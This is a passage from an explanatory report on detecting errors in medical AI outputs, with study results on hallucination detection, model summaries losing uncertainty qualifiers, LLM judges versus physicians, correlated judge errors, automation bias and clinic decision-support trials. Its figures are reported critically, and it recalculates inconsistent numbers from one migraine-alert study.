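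If "embolism" has a probability of 0.9 with the notes and 0.3 without them, its log probability rises by ln 3 ≈ 1.10, which suggests that the notes support the word. If "asthma" has a probability of 0.02 both times, the change is 0, so the notes did not make the word more likely.

The method collects up to 454 such numbers per token from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 886 from larger ones. They fall into four groups:

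- Distributional signals measure how much the notes change the model's predictions, at this token and around it.
- Semantic signals measure how spread out the predictions are, for example by their entropy.
- Internal signals come from the model's intermediate calculations and include how much weight it places on the notes.
- Medical knowledge signals record whether the token belongs to a medical term and how common it is.

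A conventional classifier then learns which combinations of signals indicate unsupported text. The distributional signals were the most consistently useful for the best classifiers, and the semantic signals helped least.

Xiao and colleagues used 100 summaries by doctors and 100 by language models, in which two medical experts had marked every unsupported passage. These passages made up 7.3% of the tokens in the doctors' summaries and 2.1% in the models'. For such rare errors, the researchers prefer a score called AUPRC, which is roughly the share of flagged tokens that are unsupported, averaged over different thresholds. Flagging tokens at random would score about 0.07 on the doctors' summaries and 0.02 on the models'.

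On the doctors' summaries, Reverse Probing scored up to 0.60, while the best of eight other methods scored 0.09 with the same model. Across six models, it scored 2.9 to 6.6 times as high as the best alternative. On the model-written summaries, which are closer to what a hospital would want to check, it scored 0.19 to 0.31, only 1.1 to 2.1 times as high as the best alternative. It processed 100 summaries in under 20 minutes, while methods that generate repeated answers took 7 to 8 hours.

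Part of the gain in accuracy probably comes from training, because only Reverse Probing learned from the experts' marks. The model-written set contains only about 114 unsupported passages, so the results on it are imprecise. Reverse Probing also needs access to a model's internal numbers.

### When "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia"

A summary can misstate the evidence by leaving out uncertainty, even if it keeps every other detail. Suppose a radiologist writes "possible pneumonia in the right lower lobe" and the summary lists "pneumonia, right lower lobe". The next doctor may then treat an infection that nobody confirmed, or stop looking for another cause of the symptoms.

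Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured how often this happens. They collected 1,200 clinical documents with 9,184 expressions in which a word or phrase qualifies a medical finding, and sorted these into five levels:

| Level | Typical wording |
|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of" |
| Probably present | "likely", "suspicious for" |
| Possibly present | "may represent", "cannot exclude" |
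| Unresolved | "unclear", "indeterminate" |
| Only under investigation | "rule out", "workup for" |

Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b) summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it in plain language for the patient. They kept 33% to 55% of the findings. Of these, 34% to 46% still had the original level of certainty, while 38% to 45% had lost their qualifying words and become definite statements. About 2% were expressed with more doubt than in the original.

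Telling the models to preserve uncertain statements helped, but even in the best case, Gemini's summaries, only 63% of the retained expressions stayed at their original level of certainty. Those summaries kept 62% of the findings, so about 39% of the original expressions (0.62 × 0.63) were unchanged. The figure was 11% for Claude's plain-language versions without the instruction. Changes to the findings a summary keeps are a more serious problem than omissions, because a summary has to leave some findings out.

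BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, was around 82% for all of these outputs, so it did little to reveal the changes. The models could often recognise the expressions, though. When Du and colleagues gave Gemini single sentences, it identified the level correctly 78% of the time. A separate check that compares the level of each finding before and after rewriting might therefore catch many of the changes.

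These figures are approximate, because a program extracted the expressions and two reviewers found only 82% of a sample correct. Over a third of the expressions are plain denials such as "no pneumonia", so the results cover denial as well as doubt.

A summary can mislead in the same way by leaving something out. "The X-ray showed possible pneumonia" and "she received antibiotics" might both be true of the breathless woman. If the summary omits a later CT scan that showed no pneumonia, every statement would still pass a claim-by-claim check.

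### Grading a whole answer

A second model can grade a complete answer using a physician's marking scheme instead of checking its claims. This works well for some tasks. The review *Artificial Authority* describes a test in which OpenAI's o3-mini graded summaries of medical records. The review reports an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.82 between the model's scores and those of clinicians. The model took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician.

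Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, found less consistent results on five tasks in diagnosis, treatment and note-writing. They counted two scores as agreeing if they were within 1 point on a scale from 0 to 5, or within 10% of the maximum on other scales. On emergency cases, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians 91% of the time, compared with 88% agreement among physicians. On treatment decisions, the highest agreement for any model was 84%, compared with 95% among physicians. On one set of diagnostic cases, agreement was 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 30% for GPT-5 and 28% for Claude.

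A judge that is too strict on one task can be too lenient on another. Claude scored answers about published hospital cases at 71% on average, while physicians scored them at 88%, but it was more generous than the physicians on emergency cases. A hospital therefore can't correct its scores by adding a fixed number of points. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and it recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion.

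Training on a few examples helped more than changing the prompt. Buckley and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 93 physician-scored answers from two of the diagnostic cases to produce a judge called PrecepTron. Its agreement with physicians on the other cases rose from 46% to 61%. A judge trained this way learns the preferences of the physicians who supplied the scores, along with any flaws in their marking scheme. For example, one scheme gives credit if the right diagnosis appears anywhere in a list of ten. GPT-5 earned that credit in 42% of published cases from only about the first 40 words, although its first choice was right in 12%.

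### Grading each step

A grade for the whole answer can miss a fault in the reasoning. In an example from *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a chain of reasoning includes an invented blood test result for a tumour marker, relies on it in later steps and still reaches the correct diagnosis.

For each of 6,500 medical questions, Zheng and colleagues paired a correct chain of reasoning with one into which models had inserted errors of 14 kinds. After 86 physicians reviewed the candidates, the dataset contained 113,910 steps labelled right or wrong. The main score is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones. GPT-5.4 scored highest among the models without special training, at 75.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on similar questions reached 86.6%.

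The average hides large differences in the kinds of errors judges make. QwQ-32B flagged 86% of the wrong steps but accepted only 16% of the correct ones in the same chains, so its flags barely distinguish wrong steps from correct ones. The trained model flagged 76% of the wrong steps and accepted 95% of the correct ones, and it raised a false alarm on only 2% of chains that had no errors.

That model found 97.5% of steps with an altered number, but only 69% of missing safety checks and 53% of missing prerequisites. For example, an answer might give the standard enoxaparin dose without first considering kidney function. Every sentence in such an answer can be true, so the judge has to notice what is missing. The errors in this test were also artificial, and may be easier to spot than those models make on their own.

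### Whether judges make the same mistakes

Hospitals might hope to solve these problems by adding judges. If three judges each miss 10% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1³ = 0.1%. If they always miss the same answers, all three still miss 10%. The correction for NOHARM's correlated tasks also gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

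where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two replies to general, non-medical requests. The errors of ten judges built from small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was still slightly more accurate than that of a more varied panel of eleven (93.3% against 91.5%). Accurate judges are therefore useful, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges would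 be.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither, a task much closer to claim checking. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. They all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those (9%). If their errors had been independent, almost none of these shared answers would have been wrong. Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people and included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the 29 answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings.

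Shared training data could explain why models make the same errors, but the evidence is indirect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike between accurate models and between models from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did, and their experiment couldn't identify the cause. Using a different type of model as a checker may not avoid shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, which returns probabilities without writing text, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

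Judges might also share a preference for fluent text, but the evidence is mixed. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic tendency for the three leading models to favour their own answers. They also retrained PrecepTron without any model-written answers for one task and found no sign that it had been rewarding a model's style. But Zheng and colleagues' trained judge found 81% of the wrong steps in reasoning based on experts' explanations and only 69% in model-written reasoning. Four of six other models showed the same pattern. The two kinds of reasoning came from different sets of questions, so fluency may not explain the difference.

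Even judges with nothing in common would make the same mistake if the source lacked the evidence. The doctors who wrote the original summaries in the VeriFact test had spoken to patients and seen notes that the database doesn't contain. VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' labels on these summaries only about 79% of the time, even after the researchers merged the two negative labels into one. If the breathless woman's record has no kidney result, every judge that reads it may accept the standard dose.

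## Human review and user feedback

Doctors and patients can find information that a model reading the record can't. If the breathless woman's record has no kidney result, a doctor can order a blood test, and the woman may remember being told that her kidneys work badly. How many errors doctors and patients catch depends on which outputs they see, how much time they have and whether the model's answer has already influenced them.

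### Three roles for people

A clinician who reviews every output before it is used has a chance to catch any error. The emergency doctor can see both the enoxaparin dose and the kidney value, and might notice that the dose is wrong for that value. But the doctor has only about a minute to check, and if they don't know the dosing rule for impaired kidney function, they will approve the dose however carefully they read.

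A clinician who sees only referred cases can spend longer on each one, but never sees the errors the system makes with high confidence, such as the one in the woman's enoxaparin dose.

A patient can supply facts that nobody recorded, such as that she stopped taking a tablet last week or ran for the bus just before her watch measured a fast heart rate. Patients are less able to judge the advice they receive. According to *But it sounded confident* (2026), people without medical training often recognised inaccurate advice from a chatbot, but they could miss errors, particularly when the condition was ambiguous or seemed harmless.

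### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence contradicts it. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested for it in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

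Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the second group's first-choice accuracy on the other three must have been about 62%. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

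The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it doesn't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. That comparison requires knowing what physicians would have answered alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw the answers of CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and could change their own answers.

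Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. How they responded to CORA depended heavily on whether they thought at least one citation supported its answer:

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

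Relying on the citations was reasonable, because CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians rating it found a supporting citation and on 65.8% when they didn't. But relying on them also led physicians to give up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. These numbers are small, and the citations were not randomly assigned. A physician who already finds an answer persuasive may be more likely to see support for it, so removing the citations would not necessarily restore the 92%.

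Doctors sometimes agree with a wrong model because they would have made the same mistake without it, so not all such agreement is automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 consultations in which 13 Spanish family doctors interviewed simulated patients by voice. When the assistant displayed a wrong diagnosis, the doctors gave the same one 55.8% of the time. When it generated a wrong diagnosis but kept it hidden, they gave the same one 38.8% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, though the study was small. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. The company that makes the assistant is among the authors' affiliations.

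Clinicians can also trust a model too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists kept their own correct answer in 85.6% of cases where the advice was wrong, but switched to correct advice in only 10% of cases where their own answer was wrong. In a small pilot with mostly nurses, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), participants made both kinds of error, accepting half of the wrong recommendations and rejecting about one in six of the correct ones. A review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. A hospital therefore can't assume that its reviewers will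 catch errors at the rate found in a study of different people doing a different task.

### Whether displayed confidence helps

Showing the model's confidence next to its answer might help a doctor decide when to doubt it, but the evidence is thin. An earlier version of the same review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, describes two studies. In one, displaying the system's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but made them worse when the system appeared highly certain. In the other, explaining the advice when certainty was low helped experts but not non-experts.

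The first result is to be expected if confident errors are common, as they were for GPT-6 Sol on MetaMedQA. A confidence display would have shown at least 0.9 beside about three-quarters of the model's wrong answers.

Wording is an even weaker signal. Participants in *But it sounded confident* rated the chatbot as confident whether it phrased its advice firmly or tentatively. Disclaimers made them slightly more willing to seek a second opinion, but the effect varied a lot between scenarios.

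A tool may also raise clinicians' confidence without making that confidence more accurate. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't. They felt somewhat more confident with the tool than without it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and their confidence did not depend on whether the tool was right.

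### A model that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians make the decisions and a tool called AI Consult checks them for mistakes. Whenever a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, GPT-4o reads the notes so far and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow offers a comment that the clinician may open, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can still leave the decision unchanged. Clinicians write down a plan before the model comments on it, so a wrong suggestion has less opportunity to influence them.

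*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares 39,849 patient visits in which clinicians were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI decision-support tool. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, reviewed the notes of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Many errors remained, as the published figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

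The warnings had little measurable effect on treatment errors until clinicians acted on more of them. In the first month, clinicians who saw the warnings left a red one unresolved in 35–40% of visits. The rate was similar in the other group, where the tool ran without showing its warnings. Penda then coached its clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among those who saw the warnings and stayed at 40% in the other group. Clinicians who saw the warnings made 4% fewer treatment errors than the other group in the first month, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 13% fewer afterwards.

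The reviewers judged only what the clinicians wrote. Because the tool also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, some of the improvement may be in the notes and not in the care. Two reviewers of the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More than 60% of patients didn't answer the calls.

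In a later randomised trial at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), researchers followed 9,347 patients of 103 clinicians for 14 days to see whether their treatment failed. They counted a treatment as failed if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had received an inappropriate prescription. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. As in the earlier study, experts judged the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes to be better with the tool.

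The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered 71.6% of these responses unjustified. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to act on the alerts. Clinicians disregarding good warnings seems to be a bigger problem in this setup than automation bias.

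### Questioning the wearer after an alert

A wearer can help check an alert from a watch. *Project Hermes* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes a system that asks the wearer about symptoms after a simple program flags a possible migraine. The program does this if the wearer's heart rate variability is unusually low, sleep was poor or stress is high. Hermes then picks questions from a fixed list, and a language model only rephrases them to suit the time of day.

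Each answer has a likelihood ratio, which compares how common that answer is with and without a migraine:

likelihood ratio of "yes" = P(yes | migraine) / P(yes | no migraine)

By Bayes' rule, the system multiplies the odds of a migraine by the ratio for each answer.

On the 23rd day of the test, the program raised a flag at 8:30 in the morning, and Hermes started with a probability of 45%, or odds of 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82. The wearer said that light was bothering her, an answer with a ratio of 3.2. Before that question, the odds were 0.41 (29%), so they rose to 0.41 × 3.2 = 1.31, a probability of 57%. The whole sequence was:

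| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 0.82 | 45% |
| No visual disturbances | 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| Light is bothering her | 3.2 | 1.31 | 57% |
| Mild throbbing in the left temple | 4.1 | 5.37 | 84% |

Hermes sends an alert if its prediction is above 70%, stops asking if it is below 20%, and otherwise asks another question, up to five times. In one case, it sent an alert at 11:23, and the wearer recorded the start of a migraine at 1:02 p.m. But she already had a mild headache when she answered the last question, so Hermes was partly detecting a migraine that had begun.

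The arithmetic is correct, but some of the inputs are doubtful. The wearer has migraines without aura, the visual disturbances that some people get beforehand. The absence of aura is therefore almost no evidence about whether she is about to have a migraine, yet it halved her odds. The published list of questions gives one-sided pain a ratio of 2.1, while the example uses 4.1 for one-sided throbbing pain. With 2.1, the final probability would have been 73%, barely enough for an alert. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the answers are independent once we know whether there is a migraine. Head pain and sensitivity to light tend to occur together, so the method probably counts some evidence twice.

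### Recalculating the Hermes results

Chakraborty tested Hermes on one 34-year-old woman for 60 days. The simple program raised 47 flags, of which 18 preceded a migraine and 29 were false alarms. After questioning, Hermes correctly alerted her to 16 migraines, missed two and let two false alarms through. If these counts are right, it removed 27 of 29 false alarms, which would be a large improvement. But several published figures don't fit the counts:

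| Measure | Published | From the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts after questioning | 16 | 16 true + 2 false = 18 |
| False positive rate before | 61.7% | 29/29 = 100% |
| False positive rate after | 12.5% | 2/29 = 6.9% |
| Specificity before | 39% | 0/29 = 0% |
| Specificity after | 88% | 27/29 = 93% |

Specificity is the share of non-migraines that get no alert, and the false positive rate is the share that do get one. The 61.7% is actually the share of alerts that were false (29/47). After questioning, that share was 2/18, or 11.1%. The published 12.5% equals 2/16, which uses the wrong number of alerts. The abstract describes the change from 61.7% to 12.5% as a 34% reduction, but it is a fall of 49 percentage points, or 80% in relative terms.

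The calibration results raise a more serious doubt. The published expected calibration error is 0.09, but the gaps listed for the five confidence groups average 0.018 when weighted by group size. The same list implies 19 migraines, not 18, and six of them had a final confidence below 60%. Hermes should not have sent an alert for any of those six, yet Chakraborty reports only two missed migraines.

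Figures from one person, even if consistent, could not show how well Hermes would work for others. The woman both answered the questions and kept the diary used to check her answers, so an alert could have influenced what she recorded. A fixed list of five questions, with an alert after three positive answers, removed 20 of the 29 false alarms and missed three migraines. This suggests that the benefit came more from asking about symptoms at all than from the choice of questions.

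### Which question to ask next

Hermes picks the question with the largest expected reduction in entropy. This makes sense when there are only two possibilities and neither is dangerous. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is the wrong aim for diagnosis, where some possibilities matter much more than others. For a patient with chest discomfort, asking about heartburn may make acid reflux look more likely without ruling out a heart attack.

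Their system, CaRDI, chooses questions to reduce the expected harm of its final answer, which consists of a leading diagnosis and a list of alternatives to keep in mind. It measures that harm as

loss = λ × (1 if the leading diagnosis is wrong, otherwise 0) + (1 − λ) × omitted share

The omitted share is the part of the correct list that the answer leaves out, with each disease weighted by its plausibility and severity. Suppose the correct list contains reflux, with plausibility 0.7 and severity 1, and a heart attack, with plausibility 0.3 and severity 5. Leaving out the heart attack gives an omitted share of 1.5 / (0.7 + 1.5) = 0.68. With λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.34, even though the leading diagnosis of reflux is right. CaRDI stops asking questions when the expected reduction in loss no longer justifies another one.

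The researchers compared choosing questions by loss with choosing them by entropy on 490 stored cases. They started each case with the patient's age, sex and one finding, and took the answers to the questions from the record. Choosing by loss lowered the average loss from 0.075 to 0.059 and the omission rate for severe diseases from 39% to 30%. The leading diagnosis was right about 96% of the time with either method, so the improvement was in the list of alternative diagnoses.

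CaRDI was also about 9 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method. It kept that lead when it chose questions by entropy, so the lead must come mostly from other parts of the system, perhaps the statistics on diseases and symptoms that it learned from training cases. Every question has a clear answer in stored records, but real patients often can't give one. The woman in the emergency department may not know whether her kidneys work normally, and a blood test is then more useful than asking her.

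### Learning from corrections

Reviewers' corrections can improve a system. Penda's red warnings about missing medical history came up too often at first, so its staff relaxed the criteria in the model's instructions. They also used clinicians' feedback to stop the tool from requesting tests that the clinics couldn't do. If a pharmacist corrects the breathless woman's enoxaparin dose, a programmer can add a rule for patients with weak kidneys. Developers can also use corrected answers to train the model, though it will learn the reviewers' mistakes too.

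Corrections give a distorted picture if reviewers see only the flagged cases. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs with 100 errors, and flags 200 outputs that contain 60 of the errors. The reviewers find that 70% of the flags are false alarms and may ask for fewer flags. They never see the 40 errors among the other 800 outputs. The random sample of visits in the first Penda study included such unflagged errors. Reviewers found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits where the tool's final colour for the diagnosis was green. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whether the colour was red, yellow or green.

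Reviewers can correct for this by also checking a random sample of the unflagged outputs. A sample of 100 from the 800 would contain about five errors, which gives an estimate of 40 for the whole group. If the sample contained no errors, the upper limit on the error rate under the 3/n rule would be 3%, or 24 undetected errors among the 800.

Late outcomes also distort the feedback. Suppose a model's wrong advice harms 2% of patients, but half of the harm appears only after a month. A hospital that checks after two weeks will count at most 1%. If it compares a model introduced two weeks ago with one it has followed for a year, the new model will look safer even if both are equally dangerous. The hospital will also undercount harm if patients don't answer follow-up calls or go to another hospital when they get worse.

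A correct warning can also look like a false alarm if the user acts on it and prevents the problem. The woman who tested Hermes took a migraine drug after the alert on day 23. If the drug had stopped the migraine, her diary would have shown no attack, and the system would have learned to give less weight to the signs that had correctly predicted it.

Finally, the corrections may reflect the model's influence on the reviewer. If a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis, the hospital will record it as confirmed, and training on those data will reinforce the error. The doctor may not recognize the mistake even after seeing later evidence. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) states in its title that physicians "struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions". In its experiments, participants saw an AI system's classifications of patients and the results of treating or not treating them.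 A hospital can get more independent judgments by having some cases reviewed by doctors who haven't seen the model's answer.

### How many errors remain after two checks

Suppose a model makes 100 errors. A rule catches 40% of them, and a reviewer working alone would catch 60%. If the two miss errors independently, the rule leaves 60 errors, the reviewer catches 60% of those, and 24 remain:

100 × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.6) = 24

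But the rule may catch mainly obvious errors, such as a dose ten times too high, which the reviewer would have noticed anyway. If the 60 errors the reviewer catches include all 40 that the rule catches, the two checks together catch 60 errors, and 40 remain. The rule then saves the reviewer some work but prevents no additional errors, and the reviewer catches only 20 of the 60 errors that the rule misses, or 33%.

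In general, the number of errors left is

remaining errors = errors × (1 − r) × (1 − c)

where r is the rule's catch rate and c is the reviewer's catch rate among errors that the rule has missed. A hospital that measures the reviewer's catch rate on all errors, and uses it for c, will overestimate the safety of the combination whenever the two checks tend to miss the same ones. It can measure c directly by planting errors that pass the rule in a set of test cases and counting how many the reviewers find.

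The reviewer may also become less careful after seeing that an output has passed the rule. If c falls to 20%, then 100 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 errors remain, more than the 40 an attentive reviewer would leave without a rule. None of these studies measured this effect for rules, but the physicians who saw CORA's citations were much less likely to resist a wrong answer when it appeared to be supported.

Shared misses are likely when both checks depend on the same information, such as a record that lacks the breathless woman's kidney value.
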